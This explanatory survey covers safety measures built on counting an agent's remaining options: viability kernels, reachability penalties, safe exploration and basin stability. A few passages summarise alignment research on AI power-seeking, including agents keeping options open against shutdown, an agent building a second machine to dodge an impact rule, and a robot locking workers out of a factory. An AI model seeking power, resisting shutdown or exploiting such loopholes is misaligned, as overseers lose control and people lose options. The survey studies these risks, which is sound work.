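# Measuring an agent's safety by the options it can still recover

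## What it means to count an agent's remaining options

Several fields measure the safety of an agent, such as a robot or software that acts on its own, by how much it can still do. Control theorists count the moves that keep a machine safe. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, count the situations an agent can still reach or the goals it could still achieve. They share the intuition that an agent has more room for error when it has more courses of action open to it.

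*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small simulation of an agent on a grid of squares. A cliff takes up three squares in the middle of the bottom row, and the right-hand column is the target. At each step, the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. All four moves are safe in the open, but only three are safe on a square beside the cliff. The agent can avoid falling from either square if every move comes out as intended. But suppose one move in ten goes in a random direction. Then the agent beside the cliff has a one in forty chance of falling at each step, while the agent in the open has none. Both squares pass a yes-or-no test of safety. A count of safe moves distinguishes them because it treats safety as a quantity, which can run low before anything has gone wrong.

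### States, actions, rewards

Most of this work models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. The *state*, s, is the situation the agent is in, such as its square on a grid or the height and speed of a running robot. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do in that state. The *transition* function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. When the outcome is certain, this simplifies to s′ = T(s, a). A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. So if it matters whether a vase is broken, the state has to include the vase's condition.

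A *reward* r(s, a) is a number the agent receives at each step, and a reward function is the usual stand-in for a goal. Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them step by step, and the *return* is the discounted total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return when γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 when γ = 0.99. The *optimal value* V_r(s) is the highest expected return that any policy could get from state s under reward function r. Several of the measures use this value.

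Rewards alone are a poor guarantee of safety. In the cliff grid, the agent loses one point for every step outside the cliff and the target. Falling off the cliff therefore stops the losses just as well as reaching the target, and from many squares it is quicker, so somebody has to add the information that the cliff is bad.

### Failing, reaching, recovering

The *failure set* is the set of states that a designer declares the agent must never enter. For the grid, it is three squares. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studies simulated running models whose failure set is every state in which the body hits the ground or starts to move backwards. The mathematics takes the failure set as given, so a bad outcome that the designer forgot to list doesn't count as failure.

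As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out, there can be states that have not failed yet but from which failure is already certain, so staying out of the failure set one step at a time is not enough. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity gets stronger near the ground. The model has five states, and the fifth is the crash. In the fourth, the ship is intact, but no thruster setting can prevent the crash.

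The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid the failure set forever. An action is viable if it keeps the agent inside the kernel. The *safety measure*, Λ, is the number of viable actions in a state, or their volume if actions are continuous.

A state is *reachable* if some policy gets the agent there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn this into a graded score. The reachability of state y from state x is

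R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. With γ = 0.9, a state five steps away scores 0.59, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. If γ = 1, distance stops mattering and the formula gives the probability of ever arriving under the best policy.

*Recoverable* describes a state or option that the agent can get back to after leaving or losing it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent pushes the box down into a corner, it can never get the box out. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. In that case the box's old position is recoverable but the exact starting state is not, so it matters whether one asks about whole states or particular options within them. Jamming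 the box in the corner counts as a failure only if the designer thought to include that corner in the failure set.

### Two traditions

The control-theory side of the subject grew out of viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date its start to 1976, when its programme came from the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" came to mean that a system can develop in more than one way from its current state, and "necessity" that its state must stay inside a permitted region at every moment. Applications include robots avoiding obstacles and economies facing scarcity.

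Aubin's *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982) contrasts the theory with optimal control, which looks for the best path and assumes a decision maker, information about the future, and a choice made once at the outset. Viability theory assumes less and identifies the controls that, at each state, keep the system within its limits. Aubin adds that the larger this set of controls is, the more flexible and robust the regulation will be, which is an early form of the idea of counting options. Heim and Spröwitz later gave a clear reason for counting them, using the example of a machine for which every state is viable but each state has exactly one viable action. Its viability kernel is as large as possible, yet only one deterministic policy keeps it going, and that policy would be hard to find and very sensitive to error.

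Alignment researchers turned to options for a different reason, which is that nobody can write down the whole failure set. For example, a reward function for a robot carrying a box across a room will probably not account for a vase in its path. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that designers can solve this by listing every possible disruption, at least in complex and varied environments.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe reward design as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct any mistakes they notice. The correction helps little if an agent working in a factory, for example, has already wrecked the equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even before anyone has stated it. They hypothesise that preserving the ability to pursue many arbitrary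 goals will usually achieve this, because abilities overlap. A smashed machine, for instance, sets back almost every plan that involves the factory. In their gridworld experiments, as few as five randomly generated reward functions were enough to steer the agent away from side effects. This is encouraging, though the gridworlds are very small.

This work produced two penalties. *Relative reachability* penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes it for increasing or decreasing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

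Related alignment research treats open options as a danger sign. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to gather power, since power helps with nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises this claim by defining POWER, roughly the average optimal value an agent could get from a state across many reward functions. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments where the agent can be shut down have those symmetries.

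The same property can look like a safety margin to a control engineer and like the beginning of a loss of control to an alignment researcher. The engineer is worried about a robot that falls over, while the researcher is worried about one that nobody can switch off.

### Floor, penalty, objective

A measure of options doesn't affect an agent's behaviour until a designer connects it to the agent's choices. Designers can do this in three main ways.

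The measure can act as a *floor*. The agent may do whatever it likes as long as its options stay above a set level, and it gains nothing from having more. Heim and colleagues set a floor on Λ by choosing a minimum λ and allowing only actions that lead to states where Λ is greater than λ. With λ = 0 the agent only has to stay viable, and a higher λ leaves more margin for disturbances. A recent example is the safety filter described in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which maps each action the agent proposes to the closest viable one, checking viability over a limited number of future steps.

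The measure can instead enter as a *penalty* on change. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state).

The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, often the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, for example in how reachable other states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty for deviating.

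Their omelette example shows how a penalty differs from a floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent loses 1 point by walking round a vase, gains 50 by making an omelette, and is penalised 5 for breaking either the vase or some eggs. The agent will spare the vase and break the eggs, which is what most people would want. If the penalty is replaced with a constraint that the starting state must always remain reachable, the omelette is forbidden however large the reward, because broken eggs can't be restored. A penalty of limited size permits the omelette, but it also lets a large enough reward outweigh any amount of damage.

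The third use is as an *objective*, which the agent maximises either alone or alongside the task. Massiani and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices. A policy that never takes an unsafe action can choose only among the viable ones, so with n viable actions its entropy is at most ln n. This limit is 1.39 in the open and 1.10 beside the cliff, so the bonus draws the agent away from the edge. As the researchers raised the weight on the bonus, the agent's path swung wider and took longer to reach the target. When they removed the task reward and started the agent on the left, its most likely path led to the top-left corner instead of the target.

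These uses may give an agent quite different incentives even when the underlying measure is the same, so "this agent preserves its options" is an incomplete description unless the speaker specifies a floor, a penalty or an objective. It is also open to dispute whether an agent should be rewarded or penalised for having more control. One measure of control is *empowerment*, the information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli note that Dario Amodei and colleagues, in their 2016 work on AI safety problems, considered having agents *minimise* empowerment, reasoning that more control tends to mean larger side effects.

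### Which options, weighed how, and whose

Three choices separate the measures from one another, and much of the disagreement between them comes down to these.

The number of options an agent has depends on which options are counted. In the target column of the cliff grid, all four actions leave the agent where it is. Counting viable actions gives a square there a score of four out of four, while counting reachable states gives it a score of one, for the square itself. Both counts are correct, so a person told that the agent "has plenty of options" would want to know which one the speaker used.

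A count of options also depends on how much weight each option gets. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a score that measures only whether the agent can return to its starting state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, since one is enough to rule out a return. Discounting also weights options, because it favours those the agent can reach sooner. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of work on limiting an AI's effect on the world, Naiff and Goel (2023) relay a more extreme example, in which an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. If impact means mass displaced, killing every human is trivial by comparison. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so the weights have to come from something other than physics, and the obvious source is what humans care about.

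The remaining choice is whose options to count. Relative reachability and AUP both concern what the agent itself could do. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical and describe a loophole in some of them. If a rule stops an agent from increasing its own abilities, the agent may be able to build a second machine that the rule doesn't cover and let that machine acquire the power. A rule against *losing* abilities does not have this weakness.

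An agent can also preserve its own options without preserving those of the people around it. A robot that locks a factory from the inside may keep every option it had while the workers outside lose most of theirs. Measures of *human power* count people's options instead, by estimating how many different goals a human could attain, given how the humans and the AI behave.

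## The volume of actions that avoid failure

Counting the actions that keep an agent safe starts with a list of failures and works backwards. The definition of the viability kernel given earlier is hard to apply directly, because nobody can check an infinite future. Heim and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which the kernel is the largest set of non-failing states where every state has at least one action leading back into the set. This definition requires checking only one step from each state, because an agent that stays in the set after each action will always have another action that keeps it there.

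The *viable set* is the set of all state-action pairs (s, a) for which the next state, T(s, a), lies in the kernel. A state is in the kernel if at least one viable pair starts there, so anyone who has the viable set can work out the kernel. The reverse doesn't hold, because the kernel alone doesn't show how many ways there are to stay inside it.

### Trimming the doomed moves

Heim and Spröwitz computed both sets for two simple models of running, each a point mass on a springy leg. They looked at the runner once per stride, at the top of its flight, when its state can be described by a single number, the share of its energy that comes from height rather than speed. The action is the leg's landing angle. They simulated one stride from each physically possible combination on an 800 by 800 grid of states and angles, and recorded whether the runner reached another flight or failed.

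The rest of the algorithm works on this lookup table:

1. Keep every state-action pair that does not fail at once.
2. List the states that still have at least one pair.
3. Delete every pair that leads to a state not on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops changing.

A made-up example shows why one pass isn't enough. A boat is on a river above a waterfall, at one of four places, A to D, with D nearest the edge. At each step the crew paddles upstream or downstream. From A, paddling upstream keeps the boat at A and paddling downstream takes it to B. From B, the boat can go back to A or on to C. At C the current is so strong that the boat drifts to D even if the crew paddles upstream, and paddling downstream sends it over the waterfall. At D, both actions send it over.

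| Stage | Pairs deleted | States with a move left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C downstream; D upstream; D downstream | A, B, C |
| First pass | C upstream, which leads to D | A, B |
| Second pass | B downstream, which leads to C | A, B (no change, so stop) |

A boat at C has not failed and has a stroke that avoids immediate failure, but the first pass removes C because that stroke leads to D. The removals spread upstream by one step per pass. On a finite grid the procedure must end, because every pass that changes the list removes at least one state.

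In the running models, the trimming removed almost nothing because, apart from a few corner cases, a runner that got through the next stride could always have kept going. The algorithm trims more in systems with a lot of momentum or a long delay between mistake and crash.

### Counting what is left

The safety measure Λ(s) is the number of pairs in state s that remain after the trimming. On the river, Λ(A) = 2, Λ(B) = 1, and Λ(C) = Λ(D) = 0.

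Heim and colleagues also define a version for state-action pairs:

Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(T(s, a)).

This is the number of viable actions the agent will have after it takes action a. This version is more useful for choosing what to do, because it gives each available action a score. From A, paddling upstream scores 2 and paddling downstream scores 1, so both are safe, but paddling upstream leaves more room for a mistake.

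In their five-state spaceship example, the pilot has three choices at each step: two levels of thrust, or letting the ship fall. States 1 to 3 all pass a yes-or-no test of viability, but the measure distinguishes state 3, where Λ(3) = 1 means that only one of the three choices avoids an eventual crash. That choice keeps the ship in state 3, because the ship can no longer return to states 1 or 2, so the pilot must repeat it at every step from then on. The measure is less informative outside the kernel, where it gives 0 both to state 4, from which a crash is inevitable, and to state 5, in which the ship has crashed.

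The floor λ defines a *safe level set*, the states where Λ is greater than λ. The state-action version contains the pairs that lead to those states. With λ = 0, these sets are the kernel and the viable set, and the agent can stay there indefinitely by the one-step argument. With λ = 2 in the spaceship example, the pilot may move only to states where all three choices are viable.

Heim and colleagues state that an agent can hold any level λ indefinitely in this way. For levels above zero, this needs an extra condition, because a state can have many viable actions that all lead to the same bottleneck. Suppose a room has three safe doors that all open onto the same narrow ledge, where only one move is safe. The room scores 3, so it belongs to the level set for λ = 2, but every way out leads to the ledge, which scores 1.

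The fix is to trim a second time, treating every state with Λ at or below λ as a failure. Every remaining state has Λ above λ and a move that leads to a remaining state, so an agent that starts in one can keep Λ above λ forever. On the river with λ = 1, only A remains, and the boat stays there by paddling upstream. A designer who wants a lasting margin should use this trimmed set rather than the raw one.

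### Same kernel, more room

Heim and Spröwitz studied one running model with a straight leg and an ordinary linear spring, and another with a knee and a spring in the joint, which makes the leg's stiffness nonlinear. Both can keep running from exactly the same states, but the kneed runner's viable set is 36% larger.

To test whether the extra volume was useful, they added errors to the landing angle and kept only the choices that would leave the runner safe forever for any error up to a fixed limit. With the straight leg, no such choice remained once errors could exceed 10.75 degrees, while with the kneed leg some remained up to 20 degrees. In this case, a larger viable set did go with greater tolerance of error, and the difference could not have been seen from the kernel alone.

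They then used the volume as a design target. An optimiser adjusted the leg stiffness settings of a simulated one-legged robot to make the viable set as large as possible. On a scale where 1 means every action is viable in every state, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.23, while the kernel hardly changed. The scale depends on the ranges chosen for each variable, so the ratio between the two scores is more meaningful than either score alone. The main attraction of this approach, for someone building a robot that will later learn to run by trial and error, is that they don't have to specify a gait or a controller first.

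### Learning the measure by failing

All of this requires the transition map, which is rarely available for a real robot. Heim and colleagues therefore estimate Λ_Q from experience. The agent takes action a in state s, observes the next state s′, and finds out whether it has failed. The update is

Λ̂_Q(s, a) ← 0 if the agent failed, and Λ̂(s′) otherwise,

where the hat marks an estimate. Only failures supply hard facts here. Every other update copies one estimate into another.

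For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that endless random sampling drives the estimate to 0 for every pair that isn't viable. States where every action fails immediately reach 0 first, then the states that lead only to those, and so on backwards, much as in the trimming algorithm. For the estimates of viable pairs to be right as well, they have to start too high, because an estimate that wrongly drops to 0 may never recover. But high initial estimates also encourage the agent to try actions that crash it.

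The practical version handles this conflict with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values. For each state-action pair it returns a bell curve, which gives both a best guess and an uncertainty. The share of the curve below zero stands for the probability that the pair is not viable. The algorithm draws two sets from these curves:

- The *optimistic set* contains the pairs whose probability of being viable passes a threshold. The algorithm uses it to compute Λ̂(s′) in the updates, so that it doesn't write off viable moves too early.
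- The *cautious set* contains the pairs that lead to a state with some chosen margin of safety, with a probability threshold at least as strict. The agent picks its actions from this set, and among them it takes the one with the most uncertain estimate, since that one has the most to teach.

If the cautious set is empty in the current state, the agent takes whichever action is most likely to belong to it.

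The researchers tried this in two simulations. In the first, a continuous version of the spaceship, they deliberately chose a starting guess that lay mostly outside the true viable set. After 250 samples, about 20 of which (8%) ended in failure, the estimate had nearly converged to the true set. In the second, the straight-legged runner, the algorithm started from a small region around a known stable gait and took its smoothness assumptions from a simulation whose spring was 20% too soft. After 500 samples, again with 8% failures, its estimate was slightly conservative but covered nearly the whole viable set.

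The runner failed mostly along one border of the viable set, where the geometry of the leg makes the measure drop abruptly and the smoothness assumption is false. Along the other borders, Λ shrinks gradually, and the algorithm could infer where the edge was with few or no failures. A graded measure therefore also helps during learning.

No guarantee holds before the estimate has converged. Without a model, any untried action could be fatal, and the probabilities are only as good as the smoothness assumptions behind them. Replacing endless sampling with confidence thresholds also gives up the proof that the estimate will converge to the true measure. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems whose failures are undesirable but not critical, such as small legged robots. Twenty crashes might be acceptable for such a robot, but they wouldn't be for a passenger aircraft.

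### Putting a price on failure

A cruder but common practice in reinforcement learning is to subtract a large penalty, p, from the reward when the agent fails, and hope that this is enough to make it avoid failure. *Safe Value Functions* works out when the penalty is large enough.

The main theorem assumes that an agent outside the kernel will fail within some fixed time T_f, whatever it does. Under this assumption, all optimal policies avoid failure from every viable state when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold p*. These policies are also the best for the original task among those that never fail, so a penalty larger than necessary does not harm optimality.

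An agent inside the kernel can always choose a course that never fails, so its optimal value has a lower limit that doesn't depend on the penalty p. An agent outside the kernel must incur the penalty within T_f steps, and discounting can reduce it to no less than γ^(T_f) · p. Raising p therefore lowers the value of states outside the kernel without limit. When p is large enough, even the most rewarding way of leaving the kernel is worth less than the worst way of staying in it.

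The required penalty can be very large because the formula for p* contains the factor 1/γ^(T_f). With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 2.9 if doomed states fail within 10 steps, and about 194 if failure can take 50. So if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

In a worked example, a robot drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. It loses reward at a rate of 1 while driving and, because the reward is badly designed, gains reward at the same rate while falling off the edge. If the agent's discounting time is 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time and about 39 for a fall lasting 3.

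The threshold also depends on the task reward. The paper's second example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the satellite is rewarded only for staying at the equilibrium point, any positive penalty is enough. A reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, regardless of speed, raises the threshold to 111, because the satellite can collect that reward while moving quickly towards failure. A reward that discourages high speeds and heavy thruster use raises it to 136. A designer who changes the reward without changing the penalty may therefore unknowingly remove the protection.

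A penalty of this kind keeps the agent viable but adds no safety margin. Once p exceeds p*, the values inside the kernel no longer depend on p, so a penalty of a million keeps the agent no further from the edge than one just over p*. The penalty therefore enforces λ = 0 but no higher value of λ. The entropy bonus that Massiani and colleagues used in the cliff grid is one way to add a margin.

The result also does not hold when the designer is willing to accept some risk. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example with a safe action and a risky one, in which the best policy within the risk budget takes the risky action 10% of the time. The optimal agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture is equally good, including failing every time, so no penalty makes the policy the designer wanted the only optimal one.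 The proof also assumes that outcomes are certain and that the agent knows its value function exactly. Whether a finite penalty still works when a neural network approximates that function is an open question.

### Dimensions, models and grids

The trimming algorithm is simple, but its table grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 800 points per variable, two variables need 640,000 entries and four need about 410 billion. The one-legged robot has eight state variables and two motor torques, so Heim and Spröwitz let a low-level controller manage the joints and described the rest with four variables. Even then they used only 160,000 points, equivalent to 20 per variable. They report that faster algorithms for special classes of system generally reach 6 to 10 dimensions.

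A coarse grid can also give wrong answers. Heim and Spröwitz expected theirs to err only on the conservative side, but *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that, in general, standard grid algorithms may classify unsafe states as safe at any finite resolution. The algorithms' guarantee applies only as the grid becomes infinitely fine.

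Much of the current work uses a related tool, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state the best achievable answer to the question of how close the system will ever come to failing. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it as

V(s) = the maximum, over all controls, of the smallest distance to the failure set along the path.

The states where V is at least 0 make up the kernel. Like Λ, V is a graded margin, but it measures distance from failure, while Λ measures how many moves are safe. V can therefore be large where Λ is small. For example, a walker on a long, straight tightrope high above the ground may be able to stay far from the ground forever and still have only one safe direction to step in.

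According to Wang and colleagues, the choice of method depends mostly on the number of state variables and whether the equations of motion are known. Grids give the closest approximation for small systems with known equations. They recommend neural networks for larger ones, and reinforcement learning for systems that can only be run and observed.

Neural networks have made it possible to handle systems with considerably more dimensions. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, handle benchmark problems with up to 80. They train backwards in stages from a fixed final time, so each network covers only a short period. A filter they trained in simulation for track racing also kept a physical radio-controlled car from colliding. However, their sets cover a finite horizon, and the networks only approximate them.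 Because neural methods recover the exact values only when their training error is zero everywhere, *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to overestimate the danger zone, so that moderate errors are more likely to reduce performance than safety.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) probably describes the closest descendant of the trimming algorithm. The method needs no model of the dynamics and no data beyond a fixed set of recorded transitions. The first layer contains the states that haven't failed, the next contains those that can stay safe for one step, then two, and so on. A neural network learns each layer from the one before. If computed exactly, the layers shrink towards the viability kernel.

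A later layer can still remove an unsafe state that the network wrongly keeps, but it cannot restore a safe state that the network wrongly discards. States that depended on the discarded one may then be discarded too. The method therefore protects any state that was followed by enough safe steps in the recordings.

Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The learned set overlapped with a reference computed on a fine grid by 99.3%. It wrongly included 0.4% of the unsafe states and excluded 0.6% of the viable ones. Training took 46 seconds, against about 50 minutes for a rival method that was about equally accurate and had been given the car's dynamics. They also used the estimates to check proposed actions in 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. Average violations stayed within the permitted limit on all 17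 but were above zero on 12. The method can recover only the part of the kernel that the recorded behaviour covers. If no driver in the data ever braked hard, it cannot identify hard braking as safe.

### What "for ever" means when outcomes are random

Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal jolt at every step, and no policy can reduce it. It has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving a million. Under a strict reading, its viability kernel is empty, although the agent is quite safe for most purposes. Massiani and colleagues use the strict reading, which requires the agent to avoid failure with probability 1. This requirement is workable if there is some region where no disturbance can cause failure.

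Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, show that such a shelter is necessary. They consider systems with a fixed controller, continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and independent disturbances of limited size. Some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe region contains a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a set, the system will eventually fail from every starting state, with probability 1.

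Wu and colleagues first compute a shelter from the known dynamics. They then use a finite sample of disturbances to certify starting states from which the system will probably reach the shelter without failing on the way. This gives a guarantee over infinite time, with a stated probability and confidence, even though nobody knows how the disturbances are distributed.

When the disturbances have no upper limit, researchers usually drop the requirement that the agent stay safe for ever. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines safety as avoiding failure over a fixed number of steps with a prescribed probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* similarly defines the kernel as the set of states from which some policy stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses T and δ. A longer horizon or a smaller δ gives a smaller kernel,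 so a claim that an agent is "viable" in this sense should state both values.

The method learns a model of the environment, estimates where that model is unreliable, and trains a safety filter to avoid both failure and the unreliable regions. As new data makes the model reliable in more regions, the filter allows more actions. For each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the action space and rules out everything on one side. A number between 0 and 1 controls how restrictive the boundary is. Near 0 the filter allows almost every action, at one half it allows half of the action space, and near 1 it allows almost nothing. This number serves as a rough, learned stand-in for Λ, and training lowers it wherever safety permits.

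The researchers tested the filter on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and 6 action variables, far too many for a grid to handle. The filter cut failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods, and no training run on the cart task had more than one failure. An algorithm with no safety mechanism earned higher rewards on both tasks, and on the walker the region where the model was reliable grew slowly. The evidence for the approach is good, but it comes from two simulated tasks, and the filter is safe in the environment only to the extent that the learned model is accurate.

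All of these methods still require somebody to define failure. The learning algorithm of Heim and colleagues doesn't require the failure set in advance, but after each step the agent must receive a signal of whether it has failed, for example from a sensor that detects falls. Wang and Zhang's method requires recordings in which violations are already marked.

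## Avoiding failure and being able to return

An agent can avoid failure forever and still be unable to undo what it has done. State 3 of the spaceship example is in the viability kernel, but states 1 and 2 are not recoverable from it. The safety measure Λ happens to be low in state 3, but it doesn't measure whether the ship can return to earlier states. If all three choices kept the ship in state 3, Λ would be 3, but the ship still couldn't return to state 1 or 2.

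### Working backwards from a target

Control theorists study return with the *back-reachable set*, which contains every state from which some course of action gets the system to a chosen target in finite time. When outcomes are certain and there are finitely many states, this set can be computed by starting with the target, adding every state that has an action leading into the set, and repeating until there is nothing left to add. This is the opposite direction to the trimming algorithm.

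Heim and colleagues report that the back-reachable set and the viability kernel often coincide in practice. They do so when the kernel is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state in it to any other. Suppose that the target is a state in the kernel and that failure is final. Any state from which the agent can reach the target must be viable, because the agent can go to the target and stay safe from there. If the kernel is ergodic, the agent can also reach the target from every viable state, so the two sets are the same. The sets coincide for the boat above the waterfall, which can move freely between A and B, but not for the spaceship if the target is state 1, which it can't reach from state 3.

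The choice of target also matters. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that fails only if it can no longer move its body, and whose target is a particular place. If obstacles block the path, the robot may be able to walk around safely forever but be unable to reach its target.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Learning algorithms usually explore by favouring states they have rarely visited. The guarantees for this approach assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that most physical systems aren't ergodic. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover on its own after a crash. They therefore define safe exploration as visiting only states from which the agent can probably return.

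In their set-up, the agent leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o. At some random time T, its operators recall it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The agent is unsure how its environment works, so it has a belief β, a probability distribution over possible transition functions. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

E_β E_(s₀, π_o) [ E_(S_T, π_r) [B] ] ≥ δ.

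S_T is the agent's state at the moment of recall, and B is 1 if the agent ever gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The innermost expectation is therefore the probability of getting home from S_T. The outer two expectations average this probability over the states the agent might be in when recalled and over the environments the agent believes possible. With δ = 0.9, the agent must have at least a 90% chance of returning.

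This condition applies to whole policies, not to a list of safe states, because a step that is acceptable once may be disastrous if the agent keeps repeating it. It also requires a single return policy that works in every environment the agent considers possible. If the agent knows that one of two roads leads home but doesn't know which, a way back exists, but the agent may take the wrong road.

The agent also cannot average its uncertainty into one map. For example, a door on the way home might be locked or unlocked with equal probability. On the averaged map, each push opens the door half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. But if the door is actually locked, pushing will never open it.

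Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a pessimistic estimate of the chance of return. They use the averaged map but subtract a penalty at each step for that step's uncertainty. The algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the most informative outbound policy that keeps the estimate above δ. It repeats both calculations after every move. The result is safe if the belief is right, but the agent will reject some safe routes. In one small test, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

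Their main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The researchers ran it for 15,000 steps and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
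| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious setting in the table more than doubled what the rover learned. A constraint based on the averaged map did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. Among the constrained runs, however, the rover learned more when it accepted more risk, and the best result came from allowing up to a 30% chance of being stranded. An operator with one very expensive rover would probably accept less risk, though a guaranteed return was not possible on this terrain.

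*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation for environments where each action has a certain outcome. Its algorithm starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, using measurements at visited states to estimate whether nearby ones are safe.

### Returning after a disturbance

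An agent may also end up somewhere because something pushed it there. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, measure how likely a system is to return after a push of random size and direction. The *basin of attraction* of a state, B, is the set of starting points from which the system settles into that state by itself. If Q is the range of states that disturbances might push the system into, *basin stability* is the share of Q that lies in the basin:

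S_B = volume(B ∩ Q) / volume(Q).

To estimate S_B, they draw random starting points from Q, simulate each one, and count how many return. The standard error is √(S_B(1 − S_B)/n) for n simulations, so 500 runs give an error below 0.023. This error doesn't depend on the number of state variables, whereas the tables used to compute viability kernels grow exponentially with it. Sampling is much easier because the system's behaviour is fixed, so nobody has to search for the best action at each step. But this also means that a low score may show only that the current controller is poor.

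Their forest example shows what the measure adds to older ones. Trees help produce the rain they need, so a forest grows back if its cover stays above a critical threshold, but dies off and becomes savanna if its cover drops below it. In the model, forest cover C changes at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC above the threshold and −xC below it, where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. The healthy forest has a cover of 1 − x/r.

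With r = 1 and x = 0.4, numbers chosen here for illustration, healthy cover is 0.6. If a disturbance is equally likely to leave the cover anywhere between 0 and 1, basin stability is 0.8 when the threshold is 0.2, and 0.5 when a drier climate has raised the threshold to 0.5. Traditional stability analysis measures how fast the forest recovers from a very small disturbance. This speed is the same in both cases, so the analysis would not show that the forest had become easier to destroy.

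Researchers later calculated basin stability for a model of the Northern European power grid, which has 236 nodes and 320 connections. They simulated 500 random large disturbances at each node and scored the node by how often the whole grid returned to its common frequency. Nodes in or next to dead ends tended to score badly. After the researchers added 27 lines, about 8% of the total, every node scored at least 0.30. The wiring was real, but the researchers placed the generators and consumers at random, so the scores are evidence about the grid's layout, not its actual risk of blackouts.

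Measuring a basin only by its volume can miss a direction in which a small disturbance would push the system out. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) points out that a basin may extend infinitely far one way and only a short distance another, so its area is infinite but its resilience is limited. Menck and colleagues suggest combining basin stability with a realistic distribution of disturbances, which helps if that distribution is known.

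Basin stability also ignores how long the return takes and what happens during it. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) accounts for time with *basin-time*, which counts only the part of the basin from which the system returns within a set time. The paper also measures the expected and slowest rates of return. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* tests whether the system stays within a desirable region throughout. In its power grid example, some disturbed states return to normal operation only after large swings in frequency. Basin stability would count these states as successes, although equipment might not survive the swings.

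### Resilience as the cost of return

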